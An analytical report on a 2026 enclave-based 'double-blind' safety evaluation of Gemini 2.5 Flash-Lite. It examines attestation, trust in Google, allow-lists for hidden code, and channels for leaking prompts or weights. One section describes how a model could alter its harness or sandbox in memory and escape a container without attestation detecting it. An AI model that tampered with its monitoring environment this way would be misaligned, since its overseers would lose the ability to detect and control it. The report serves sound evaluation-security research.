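The operator's lack of access depends on a locked-down system image. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes it as a minimal operating system that runs a single container, with remote login off and system files read-only. A program called the launcher downloads the container, measures it and its settings, and starts it. The operator can still change some things from outside, including the download address, so it could point the launcher to a different container, but that container's hash would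 then appear in the measurements.

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* also describes a debug version of the system for use with dummy data, in which SSH is on and the operator has complete control of the virtual machine. A data collaborator has to write its policy to refuse the debug version, but the seven checks in Google's tutorial don't include this one. In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), consultants at NCC Group, a security company that Google hired to test the system, warned that people writing access rules might omit this check because they don't appreciate how much it matters.

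The token usually unlocks a collaborator's data in the following way.

1. The enclave sends its signed measurements and event log to Google Cloud Attestation, the default checking service.
2. The service verifies the signature, replays the log and compares the results with reference values and policies that, according to Google Cloud, Google maintains.
3. If everything matches, the service issues a short-lived token that lists its findings, including the container's hash, and signs it.
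4. The enclave presents the token to the system that guards the collaborator's decryption key.
5. That system compares the token with the collaborator's own conditions and releases the key if they are met.

Each collaborator sets the conditions for its own key, so none can approve a program for the others. Pey and colleagues noted that someone might be able to use a token from outside the virtual machine it describes. This is a good reason to keep tokens short-lived and bind them to a connection, as the tutorial does.

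The pilot seems to have worked more like the tutorial than like this list, since Trask and colleagues describe prompts and weights going directly into the enclave over encrypted connections. The order of events was the same, with attestation letting the parties approve the code before the encrypted prompts and weights went in, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's report on the pilot.

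### Where the pilot's checks fell short

Trask and colleagues disclose that nobody outside Google can reproduce the Confidential Space system image. Its source code is open, but each build takes private signing keys as inputs, presumably because Google signs some of the files. Anyone who compiles the source without those keys gets different files and a different hash. AVERI could therefore confirm that the enclave was running an image Google had released, but not that Google had built this image from the published source. AVERI's check would still have passed if extra code had been compiled into the image before release.

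In principle, an outsider could get around this by rebuilding everything else and copying the signatures from the released image. That would work only if the signatures were all that varied between builds, and Trask and colleagues do not report that anyone has tried it.

They also disclose that the pilot relied on Google's services "to sign and verify the attestation report". On a TDX machine, an Intel-certified key signs the report itself, so the signature they mean is probably Google's own, on the token. Their design has each participant check the hardware's report independently, without relying on another party or a central service, but in the pilot a Google service checked it. Whoever controls that service could in theory issue a valid token for a machine running different software. This weakness affects only the evaluators, since Google loses nothing by trusting its own service. AVERI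 was trying to hide its prompts from Google but depended on Google for the assurance that they were hidden.

When they announced the pilot, Isaac and colleagues wrote that Confidential Space made it possible to "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model stayed private. Cryptography can show that Google's service signed a token and that nobody has altered the token since. Anyone relying on the token still has to trust Google that its contents were accurate when signed and that the system image matches its source.

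### Partial remedies

Trask and colleagues mention that Google publishes reference values for the system image, so anyone can look up its expected measurements. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes a similar arrangement for the firmware. A user takes the firmware's hash from the attestation report, downloads Google's signed statement about the firmware, and compares the two. The user can also download the firmware and hash it.

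The published values help protect against a rogue administrator who loads firmware that Google never released. They also make it riskier for Google itself to cheat, because it would have to sign a statement for any special version and might leave evidence behind. But they cannot rule out cheating by Google, because it can sign as many statements as it likes.

Trask and colleagues add that outsiders have validated the process that builds the system image, though they don't name the outsiders or describe the checks. Such a review can show that the process makes it hard to slip in unreviewed code. It is weaker evidence than a rebuild because it covers the process in general, not the particular image used in the pilot.

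For Pey and colleagues' public assessment, three consultants spent 34 person-days in May and early June 2025 testing Confidential Space on Intel TDX. They found seven low-severity issues, five minor ones and no major vulnerabilities. They attacked the running system and read the launcher's source code, but did not test whether Google's images match their source. They did this work almost a year before Confidential Space's H100 support became generally available.

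The most relevant remedy is Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service. Yu, Yeluri and colleagues explain in *Intel Tiber Trust Authority Integrates with Google Cloud Confidential Space* that customers in regulated industries wanted the company that checks the machine to be separate from the one that supplies it. Intel's service examines the hardware, the operating system and the container, then issues its own token. A data collaborator could set its conditions to accept only Intel's tokens, so that Google could no longer approve a false machine by itself.

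According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*, support for the H100 was added on April 29, 2026 and support for Intel's service on May 20, three months before Google announced the pilot. The security company CENSUS used Intel Trust Authority, together with NVIDIA's own checking service, on early-access Google machines with the same kinds of processor and GPU as the pilot's. Independent checking of this hardware therefore appears feasible. However, neither Trask and colleagues, Isaac and colleagues, nor OpenMined say that the pilot used Intel's service, and the statement that it relied on Google's suggests that it did not. Support for Intel's service may also have come too late, depending on when the work took place.

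Using Intel's service still requires some trust in Google, although Pey and colleagues wrote that it "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google". By default, the service compares the enclave's measurements with reference values that Google supplies and signs. Pey and colleagues' list of threats includes an insider who changes those values so that Intel's service accepts altered firmware. Intel could have told AVERI that the machine was running Google's system image, but AVERI would still have had to trust Google about what the image contained. Removing both kinds of reliance on Google would require an independent checker and a system image that outsiders can rebuild.

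### Changes after the software has loaded

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could one day help test highly advanced models, for example on their hacking skills. They write that if such a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the software that runs it and carries out its actions), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would "immediately come to a halt". Confidential Space does not work this way, according to Google Cloud's description.

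Attestation measures software when the software loads. According to Google Cloud's security overview, attestation detects changes made before the check, and the locked-down system is supposed to prevent changes afterwards. Even the run-time registers change only when software submits a new measurement, and a program can overwrite part of the computer's memory without submitting one. If a model took control of its harness this way, the registers would keep their old values, and a new report would still carry a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the expected hash. The same gap allows the attack in Trask and colleagues' example, where an administrator logs in and edits the code after the enclave has shown its hash. The startup measurements don't cover the weights, because Google sends those in afterwards.

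A mismatch leads the checker to withhold data, but it doesn't stop the machine. By the time a model is running, the prompts and weights are already inside the enclave, so it is too late to withhold them. Confidential Space renews its tokens during long jobs, but each renewal reads the same registers.

While running, the system checks each block of its read-only files every time it reads them from the disk, so an altered system file would cause an error. This check doesn't protect programs already in memory or the writable partition that holds the container. That partition is encrypted, but the encryption is meant to guard against an operator outside the enclave.

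The locked-down system therefore has to prevent such changes, which makes some of the low-severity issues that Pey and colleagues found look more serious. Most processes ran with full administrator rights and no sandbox. A tool for confining programs was switched on but had no rules to enforce. The kernel could check signatures on add-on modules but did not require them. Pey and colleagues considered a break-out from the container a low risk because the container already handles all the secret data, so a thief would gain little by leaving it. That makes sense for theft, but a model that tried to change its surroundings could break out and gain control of software it was not meant to touch.

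To get the effect Trask and colleagues describe, engineers would have to add a monitor that keeps hashing the running code and the weights and can shut the machine down. The monitor would have to run where the model could not reach it, even if the model took over the operating system.

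## How each side's hidden code is approved and confined

An enclave protects its user from the company that runs the computer. The pilot had two users, Google and an evaluator, who also needed protection from each other. Memory encryption cannot provide this, because the weights and the prompts must both be inside the enclave, where the software can read them. The software determines what happens to them there, so both users have to agree on it first.

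### Two millionaires and one program

In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed a puzzle in which two millionaires compare their fortunes without revealing them, and he solved it with cryptography alone. In the enclave version that Trask and colleagues use, one millionaire launches the enclave with a short open-source program. Both read the program, check through attestation that the enclave is running it, and only then send their balances. Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment* turns the puzzle into an exercise in which Alex and Bola compare salaries. Alex writes the program and Bola operates the machine.

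Even a program that both sides have read can reveal more than they intended. If one millionaire can repeat the comparison with false balances, each answer can halve the range of possible values for the other's fortune, so 30 runs are enough to find any whole-dollar amount up to a billion. The two millionaires therefore have to agree on the number of runs as well as the program.

The millionaires' solution works because only the balances are secret, but in an AI evaluation the code may be secret too. Google must supply inference code, which could reveal to a competitor how Gemini works. The evaluator often supplies code to run the test and analyse the answers, which could reveal what it is looking for. If each side hides its code, neither can read the whole program before sending in its data. Google's hidden code might send the evaluator's prompts to Google, and the evaluator's might send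 the weights to the evaluator.

OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute did not have to solve this problem, because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and an outside researcher could see its whole architecture. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial and leaves hiding a model's architecture to future work.

### Building hidden code from harmless operations

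The 2026 design lets each side black out parts of its code. Trask and colleagues argue that the other side can still approve the code safely, and their argument has three premises:

1. Secret code consists of smaller functions, which consist of still smaller ones. At some point the pieces are so elementary that they are no longer secret.
2. The enclave can guarantee that the blacked-out parts call only operations on an agreed allow-list.
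3. No operation on the list sends data out of the enclave, or writes it to a place from which it would get out.

If all three hold, the blacked-out parts cannot send the other side's data out.

Trask and colleagues have in mind code written entirely with open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, which supply the standard operations of machine learning. The list could include an operation that adds two arrays of numbers, but not a function that starts a network server.

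The following invented function is far simpler than any real model. It turns the tokens of a prompt into scores for the possible next tokens:

```
def next_token_scores(tokens, weights):
    x = look_up(tokens, weights.vocabulary)
    for layer in weights.layers:
        x = add(x, multiply(relu(multiply(x, layer.a)), layer.b))
    return multiply(x, weights.output)
```

The fourth line holds the trade secret, which is the way each layer combines its numbers. An evaluator would receive this version instead:

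```
def next_token_scores(tokens, weights):
    x = look_up(tokens, weights.vocabulary)
    for layer in weights.layers:
        x = [HIDDEN: calls only operations on the allow-list]
    return multiply(x, weights.output)
```

The evaluator cannot tell what the hidden line calculates, but it knows that the line only does arithmetic, because "add", "multiply" and "relu" (which replaces negative numbers with zero) are on the list. If Google had added an instruction to save the tokens to a file or send them to another computer, the function would have failed the check.

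### How well the argument holds

Secret code written entirely with public libraries breaks down into public elementary operations. But developers also write their own low-level routines for GPUs, usually to make a model run faster, and those operations are themselves secret. The evaluator cannot judge whether they are harmless without reading them, which would reveal the secret. The developer could rewrite the model using public operations, but that takes work, and the rewritten model might run more slowly or give slightly different answers.

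The guarantee about the blacked-out parts depends on syft-restrict, the software that checks them against the list. This check is difficult in Python, the usual language of machine learning, because a Python program can choose which function to call while it is running. A checker that only reads the code beforehand has to reject any call whose function it cannot determine. Trask and colleagues do not explain how syft-restrict deals with this. Code still needs to be confined after a human reviewer approves it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft up to version 0.9.5 ran approved code without proper isolation, though the pilot used the later 0.10 series.

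Checking whether the listed operations are harmless is easier, because anyone can read their source code. But someone has to check each function separately. Approving all of a large library such as PyTorch would be unsafe, because it contains functions that write files as well as functions that do arithmetic.

A more basic problem is that data can leave the enclave even if no hidden code calls the network. The model's answers, for example, must go to the evaluator. Google's hidden code could use them to pass prompts to Google only if Google also received them. The evaluator's code is a greater risk because the evaluator receives that code's output, and the code could copy the model's weights into it using only arithmetic.

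Trask and colleagues seem to anticipate this, since they say the list for the evaluator's code must also exclude methods that leak intellectual property. But copying a number is a very basic operation, and whether it leaks anything depends on which number is copied, so a list of operations cannot settle the question. It would be safer to keep the weights entirely out of the evaluator's reach, so that its code can only send prompts to the model and receive answers. The pilot's setup was at least suited to this, because Google's Model Server ran the model and received prompts through a local channel.

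Error messages could also leak parts of prompts to Google, because they often include some of the data a program was processing when it failed. The enclave therefore has to withhold these messages or replace them with a fixed notice that something went wrong.

Timing is harder to control. A long answer takes longer to produce than a short one, and the operator can see when the machine is busy and how much encrypted data goes in and out. Hidden code could also vary its running time on purpose using only approved arithmetic, which an allow-list would not prevent. One defence is to make every answer the same size and release them on a fixed schedule, though this slows responses somewhat.

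Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster might reveal proprietary information about a model. The pilot used only one GPU, so that problem did not arise, but the 2026 report does not discuss timing at all. NCC Group's review of a preview version of Confidential Space excluded side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, and attacks in which the program's author takes part. The second exclusion matters here because each side writes code that the other cannot read.

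The allow-list is still worth having because it would block the network and the disk, through which hidden code could otherwise send a whole benchmark in an instant. The remaining channels are probably much slower, but a benchmark is small enough that they might still leak it. A thousand prompts are only a few hundred pages of text, while the weights of a large model fill many gigabytes.

### From preparation to results in seven steps

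PySyft organises the exchange. Trask and colleagues set out the full procedure as follows.

1. Google gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. The machine starts with drivers and an operating system suited to enclaves, and with PySyft in a container.
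3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software, using the PySyft client on its own computer, and checks the answer.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to download and develop against. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real code, with blacked-out passages if it wants them, and its secret assets.
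6. Each party receives the other's code, together with a statement from syft-restrict that the hidden passages call only operations on the allow-list. Both review what they can see and send their approval to the enclave.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code. It releases the result to one party or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

A mock has the same structure as the real asset but invented contents. A mock benchmark might contain a few harmless questions in the right format, so Google could check that its server accepts them. In the 2024 trial, a researcher could write and test a whole evaluation with mocks before either organisation exposed anything. However, a mock cannot reproduce every fault of the real model, and a fault that first appears inside the enclave is hard to diagnose when the error messages have to stay there.

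The uploaded assets are already in the enclave while the parties review the code, so PySyft has to prevent their use until both parties approve it. The 2024 trial used a safer order, in which each organisation kept its assets on its own server and moved them to the enclave only after both had approved and signed the code. The parties also shared a log of everything that happened in the project. According to MINT's description, the 2026 pilot followed the same order as the 2024 trial.

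Approval can come with conditions. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, written for an earlier version of PySyft, describes rules attached to a particular piece of code. An input policy can restrict the code to one named dataset, and an output policy can let it run only once, which would stop the millionaire from repeatedly entering false balances. That version had only a few policies built in, and OpenMined intended them to be used alongside manual review.

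Manual review was already the slowest part of the process in a 2024 trial. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues found that agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, of which participants spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds waiting for the machines. The trial used a tiny model, five rows of a public dataset and code that both sides could read in full. A commercial model's inference software would take far longer to review properly, and a reviewer under time pressure may approve code without understanding it. Participants asked for something like the padlock icon that web browsers use to show a secure connection. An icon would save time, but someone would still have to do the checks it represents.

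### What the party that launches the enclave can do

The party that launches the machine should be able to switch it off but should have no other special powers, such as reading the other side's assets or running code the other side has not approved.

According to Google Cloud's documentation, this is roughly right but depends on some settings. *Workload metadata variables* lists what the launching party can request when it starts the machine, and *Launch policies* lists the limits that the program's author can place on those requests. The table shows what applies on an ordinary production machine.

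| What the launching party might want to do | Default position | Can the author's policy change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whether the program restarts after it stops | Yes | The documentation lists no policy for this |
| Replace the program's startup command | No | Yes |
| Change settings the program reads from its environment | No | Yes, for settings the author names |
| Give the program extra system privileges | No | Yes |
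| Read the program's output and error messages | No | Yes |
| Watch how much memory the machine uses | No | Yes |

The container's author sets these policies in its labels. Changing a label changes the container's hash, so the other party can detect the change if it knows which hash to expect. It also has to read the labels before accepting that hash, because a container that always permits logging would still pass attestation if both sides had approved it without noticing that setting.

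A program's total memory use can leak sensitive information. A model, for instance, uses more memory for a long prompt than for a short one, unless its server reserves a fixed amount in advance. In an October 2024 version of *Launch policies*, Google Cloud advised program authors to block memory monitoring unless they had written the program so that its total memory use could not leak such information.

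Launching the enclave and operating the cloud are separate roles. Even if AVERI had launched the enclave, Google would still have operated the physical machine and could have observed its timing and network traffic.

### Limiting what the results reveal

The parties can also protect their secrets by agreeing to release very little. Suppose the enclave grades the answers itself and releases only the number of prompts on which the model passed. With n prompts, the count can take n + 1 values, from 0 to n. The most information it can carry is therefore

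log₂(n + 1) bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 1,000 prompts this comes to 9.97 bits. Someone who received the count could learn no more about the prompts or the weights than the answers to about ten yes-or-no questions would tell them.

This limit applies even if the hidden code is malicious. Code that faked the count to leak a secret could still return only one of 1,001 values. For the limit to hold, code that both sides can read must check that the result is a whole number between 0 and n. If the hidden code could return a decimal number instead, a standard 64-bit one could carry up to 64 bits, most of them in digits that nobody would look at. The limit covers only the result itself, so timing and error messages need separate controls.

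More detailed results carry more information. The last row of the table assumes 200-token answers, with each token chosen from a vocabulary of 250,000.

| What the enclave releases for 1,000 prompts | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One count of passes | 10 bits |
| A separate count for each of five hazards, with 200 prompts each | 38 bits |
| Pass or fail for every prompt | 1,000 bits |
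| The full text of every answer | About 3.6 million bits |

The difference between returning a single count and returning full answers matters most for the weights. A small model with a billion 8-bit weights contains 8 billion bits. Malicious evaluation code would need about 800 million runs to extract them if each run returned a single count, but only about 2,200 if each returned full answers. A limit on the number of runs would prevent extraction either way.

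The number of bits does not measure how sensitive they are. If Google received the count, ten bits could not give it the text of a thousand prompts, but one bit could reveal whether the test covered a particular hazard.

In the pilot's first test, AVERI's staff graded the answers, so the full text had to leave the enclave and the ten-bit limit did not apply to what AVERI received. This probably did Google little harm, because anyone who uses Gemini through the API also receives full answers. To release only a count, the parties would have to move the grading into the enclave. A program or another model would have to judge whether an answer was dangerous, and Google would have to approve that grader, perhaps with parts of it blacked out.

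### The Gemini code that AVERI could not check

The pilot did not fully carry out the allow-list design, which would have required Google to run Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using only layers from open-source libraries. Trask and colleagues report that removing Google's proprietary operations was too large an engineering task for the project, so neither AVERI's inspection nor the allow-list could cover all of the code.

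AVERI knew about this and accepted the setup. Trask and colleagues do not say how much of the code went unchecked, or whether the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which ran the second test, received the same warning.

This is a serious gap because Google's server received every prompt in readable form. The allow-list argument holds only if every hidden operation is harmless, and a single unchecked operation with access to the prompts and the network could send the prompts out. Yet Isaac and colleagues wrote without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, and OpenMined wrote that Google DeepMind was "unable to see" the prompts and responses. Nothing suggests that Google's code sent any prompts out, but AVERI was relying on Google's good faith for the unchecked part of the code, much as it would have under a zero-logging agreement.

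Several remaining protections made the pilot safer for AVERI than an ordinary API test. Memory encryption still hid the prompts from Google's cloud staff and the hypervisor. The prompts also never reached the servers that handle Gemini's ordinary traffic, where logging left on by mistake might have added them to a training set. On a production machine with default settings, the program's output and error messages would not have reached Google's logging service. An accidental leak was therefore much less likely, but server software sometimes sends usage reports automatically, and AVERI could not rule that out without reading all the code.

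Attestation also offered some protection against a deliberate leak, because Google would have run some risk of being caught. Trask and colleagues list Google's library for running Gemini as part of the attested software, so the measurements should identify the version that ran. If Google kept a copy and later let an auditor read it, the auditor could confirm that it was the same code. Google's unchecked code did not expose Gemini's weights to AVERI.

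The evaluators could have more protection without reading Google's code or asking Google to rewrite it. Engineers could put the Model Server in a compartment with no network or disk write access, leaving only the local channel through which it receives prompts and returns answers. Reviewers would then need to check the compartment itself, which contains no trade secrets, and the hidden code inside could call any operation. Timing could still leak information. Trask and colleagues describe the local channel but do not mention blocking other connections. The compartment would also need stronger isolation than Pey and colleagues found in Confidential Space in 2025.

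## How Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was tested

### The 2024 trial

The pilot built on OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. That trial put no secrets at risk because it used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's own models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ran the trial on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an enclave that combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestation. Neither company owned the model or the questions, so the arrangement was better in this respect than the 2026 pilot's.

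The two organisations' servers and the enclave could not connect until somebody had changed the firewall rules and both sides had approved the connection. OpenMined now says that academic work on privacy technology has largely overlooked practical problems such as how to avoid opening new holes in a firewall.

The team wanted to know whether two organisations could agree on a calculation and carry it out together, so it focused on getting GPT-2 to run, reported no score and left large workloads for later. More importantly, nobody had to decide whether an enclave was safe enough for a valuable model or an unpublished benchmark.

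MLCommons had meanwhile worked on a similar problem in medicine, where hospitals cannot freely share patient records. Its MedPerf platform tests AI models on data that never leave the institution holding them. According to Trask and colleagues, MedPerf has also evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models inside Confidential Space, the Google product that the pilot used. Some of the same people worked on both projects. Alexandros Karargyris of MLCommons led the main MedPerf paper, Rene Kolga of Google co-wrote an article about MedPerf's use of Confidential Space, and both co-wrote the joint report on the pilot.

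### AILuminate and its unused prompts

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. Version 1.0 covers twelve hazards:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- sexual content
- defamation
- violations of privacy
- violations of intellectual property
- specialised advice on elections, money, health or the law

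Normally, a group of AI models tuned for the task judges the answers. MLCommons publishes the results for English and French, giving each system an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse on prompts worded to get around its safeguards.

MLCommons holds some prompts in reserve to rotate into the benchmark, according to MINT, which cites an April 2026 MLCommons article. Trask and colleagues define the reserve set as prompts that no model has ever processed. No earlier test can therefore have left them in a company's API logs, but the people who wrote or handled them could still have leaked them.

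By that definition, the prompts AVERI used no longer belong in the reserve set, because Gemini has processed them. A cautious benchmark owner would retire such prompts after an ordinary API test. If the enclave kept them from Google, though, MLCommons can reuse them, which is the design's main practical benefit to a benchmark owner.

AVERI's selection included prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask and colleagues call the benchmark AILuminate 1.0 in their introduction, but refer to version 1.4 when they explain who defined the hazards and the criteria for a violation. Both would be right if AVERI judged prompts from the older collection by the newer criteria, but Trask and colleagues do not say that it did. The difference could affect the result, because an answer may violate one version's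 criteria and not the other's.

### AVERI's test

According to MINT's summary of AVERI's report on the pilot, the work took place in July and August 2026. Intel's independent checking service was therefore available for the test, though perhaps not for the preparations.

The test used a single Google Cloud a3-highgpu-1g machine with one 80-gigabyte H100, running PySyft from the 0.10 series and Google's Model Server. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave during startup. It also sent what Trask and colleagues call "DAT verification keys" and "security realm configurations". They do not explain either term, but these are presumably settings that Google's server software needs to run.

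AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them, whereas AILuminate usually grades answers automatically. Trask and colleagues do not say why AVERI used human graders, how many people graded each answer or how often they agreed. Human grading is manageable for a small test, but AVERI's results would not be directly comparable with AILuminate's public grades, even if AVERI released them.

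The joint report is also inconsistent about what left the enclave. In its diagram of the method, the enclave grades the answers and sends the evaluator only aggregate metrics, such as the share of prompts on which the model behaved safely. In its account of AVERI's test, AVERI staff decrypted and read the individual answers. The diagram describes the method in general, so the account of the test is the better guide to what AVERI received.

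### Singapore's test

The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model after AVERI did, using its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. An international benchmark can miss such content because a remark that seems harmless elsewhere may be inflammatory or illegal in a particular country.

Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to matter most for highly sensitive evaluations, such as those involving government bodies or cybersecurity. Singapore's test comes closer to that use than AVERI's, because the institute wrote its own questions and had no need to share them with an industry group. Trask and colleagues say almost nothing about Singapore's test beyond its subject. They describe the machine, the hazards and the grading only for AVERI's test, so it is unclear whether the institute graded answers the same way.

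| | 2024 trial | AVERI's test | Singapore's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Prompts | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Unused AILuminate prompts, number undisclosed | The institute's private prompts, number undisclosed |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | Google Cloud |
| Hardware | AMD processor, H100 | Intel processor, H100 | A GPU enclave, details undisclosed |
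| Who received the output | The researcher who started the run | AVERI | Singapore AISI |
| Published results | Timings only | None | None in the joint report |

### What the participants published

The technical report describes the pilot's methodology but contains no findings about how Gemini behaved, although Isaac and colleagues refer readers to it for the pilot's "methodology and findings". It doesn't give a score, an example answer or the number of prompts for either test, and neither does Google's announcement or OpenMined's article.

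According to MINT, AVERI gave Google a confidential report that was mostly qualitative, with some small-scale quantitative results. "Small-scale" suggests that AVERI used a modest number of prompts, perhaps far fewer than in a full run of the benchmark. AVERI's results do not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

This secrecy is compatible with the pilot's purpose, which was to try out the method. But it prevents outsiders from judging how much work the system handled or whether it failed on some of the prompts. It also means that the pilot has not yet given the public information about the model, as a safety test normally does.

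AVERI's confidential report could also have revealed something about the prompts to Google. An evaluator who wants to help a developer fix a problem has to describe it, and a detailed description of a dangerous answer can reveal much of the question. The enclave can't control what the report reveals, so the evaluator has to decide how much of the test's secrecy to give up to make its advice more useful.

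### Was it the first?

In their abstract, Trask and colleagues say they believe the test was the first use of the technology to protect the weights of one organisation's "frontier-class" proprietary model and another organisation's closed benchmark at the same time. Both OpenMined and Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that it was the world's first double-blind evaluation of such a model.

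The claim is about real secrets on both sides, so earlier work on the technique does not contradict it. The 2024 trial used public assets. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Its protocol would also work with Intel TDX, and the paper suggests adding a GPU such as the H100 for larger models. The pilot used this combination a year later.

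Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, described another demonstration two months before Google's announcement. The think tank Pour Demain had used Tinfoil's enclaves to run vllm-lens, an open-source tool for studying a model's internals. In Pour Demain's design, auditors can record a model's internal activity and steer it, whereas AVERI saw only Gemini's answers. This deeper access was slower, with a measured overhead of 33–38%. Neither of these projects seems to have involved a developer's secret model.

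The claim to be first is therefore plausible, though nobody can rule out an earlier test that its participants kept secret. The term "double-blind" is harder to justify, because AVERI accepted Google code that it could not inspect. The pilot was probably the first enclave test with real secrets on both sides, but no test has yet carried out the full design. OpenMined also writes that in every earlier AI evaluation one side had to risk exposing its secrets, but AVERI still took some of that risk here.

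### Was the model "frontier-class"?

None of the participants defines "frontier-class". "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models of the day, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was not one of them in August 2026. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated July 22, 2025, thirteen months before the announcement. MINT notes that Google presented the model at its release as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family.

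Google had also replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the time of the pilot. It published *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* in March 2026, and by mid-August a user of its developer forum was complaining about an even newer version in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement*.

Google has not disclosed the model's size, but the hardware suggests a limit. If the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory held all the weights at once, the model could have at most 80 billion 8-bit weights or 40 billion 16-bit weights. The real number would be lower, because the GPU also needs memory for the calculation. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of weights. A model with one trillion 8-bit weights would need at least thirteen H100s to hold its weights.

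"Frontier-class" is easier to defend as a description of the developer than of the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a commercial product from a leading laboratory, and its weights are secret, so testing it was a big step up from GPT-2. But it is a small model with newer successors, and Google would lose relatively little if its weights leaked. Google's willingness to put them in an enclave is therefore weaker evidence that it would do the same with its best model, especially one it had not yet released. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many H100 or B200 machines, with encrypted connections between them, as the next step.

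### How independent the participants were

All the detailed accounts of the pilot come from organisations that took part. Of the joint report's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation, nine list OpenMined, four AVERI, two MLCommons and one the Singapore institute. Andrew Trask, the lead author, lists both Google, the company with the secret model, and OpenMined, the non-profit whose software was supposed to keep the two sides apart.

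In 2020 Trask and William Isaac, who later co-wrote Google's announcement, helped write a paper on "structured transparency", which means sharing only the information a particular purpose requires. PySyft puts that idea into practice. OpenMined lists Google among PySyft's early funders, alongside Microsoft, Meta and others, and thanks Isaac and AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, for helping to guide the software over the years.

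Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has supported OpenMined's current work on secure evaluation for several years. Fortune also names it among AVERI's donors. By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target, and The Decoder reported that some of its money came from employees of AI companies.

AVERI has rules to protect its independence. According to MINT, it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and Brundage said it "didn't take any compensation for this work". It does accept free API use from six companies, including Google DeepMind. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) records that Brundage had already explained the policy on credits and cash when he launched the institute. Credits are worth money to an organisation that tests models, but a company has less influence over an evaluator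 that also receives credits from five of its competitors.

AVERI also had a non-financial reason to want the pilot to succeed. It campaigns for outside audits with deep access to companies' secrets, and it endorsed the bill that became Illinois's SB 315. Starting in 2028, that law will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them. Companies can object that such audits would expose their models, and a successful pilot is a good answer to that objection.

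The participants shared funders, colleagues and an interest in a good result, so their agreement that the system worked is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from a hostile evaluator or an outside review. This doesn't show that anyone misreported the tests, and the joint report discloses several weaknesses that could have been left out, including the uninspected code and the reliance on Google's attestation service.

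### Agreements and code review

Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck for double-blind testing is legal agreements and code review rather than computing. OpenMined thanked Google's security, legal and engineering staff, which gives some idea of who had to be involved. No participant has said how many weeks the pilot took to arrange or how many hours people spent on it.

The only measurement is the 28-minute call in the 2024 trial, which understates the human share because it took place after the organisations had agreed to take part. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues planned to measure the bureaucratic burden by how long each organisation took to collect its approvals, but they published no figure.

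That trial used only five rows of data, so it was bound to need little computing, but Trask and colleagues' conclusion probably holds for a full benchmark too. At the speed a 7-billion-weight model reaches on an H100 in confidential mode, a thousand 200-token answers would take a little over two hours, even if generated one after another. Lawyers for a large company and a government institute could easily take longer than that to agree on a contract.

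This account of the bottleneck omits engineering. The pilot avoided the work of rebuilding Gemini from open-source parts only by leaving some of Google's code unchecked. In a test that followed the full design, engineering might have taken longer than contracts.

Some of the human work should shrink with practice. Two organisations can reuse a contract, and reviewers who have approved one version of a program can concentrate on what changed in the next. But someone has to approve every change to the software, and a new evaluator has to start from the beginning.

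## Whom the participants still have to trust

Reviewers can read a program, but reading it won't tell them whether a chip has kept its secrets or whether somebody has tampered with the server. On such points AVERI had to take other people's word. Isaac and colleagues nevertheless wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That statement is the conclusion of an argument with at least six premises:

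1. Nobody has obtained the secret keys built into the Intel and NVIDIA chips, apart from the manufacturers themselves.
2. Nobody with physical access to the server has attacked it.
3. Whoever checked the attestation did so honestly.
4. The agreed software has no flaw that Google could exploit.
5. The code that AVERI could not inspect sends nothing out.
6. AVERI has kept its own keys and its own copies of the prompts safe.

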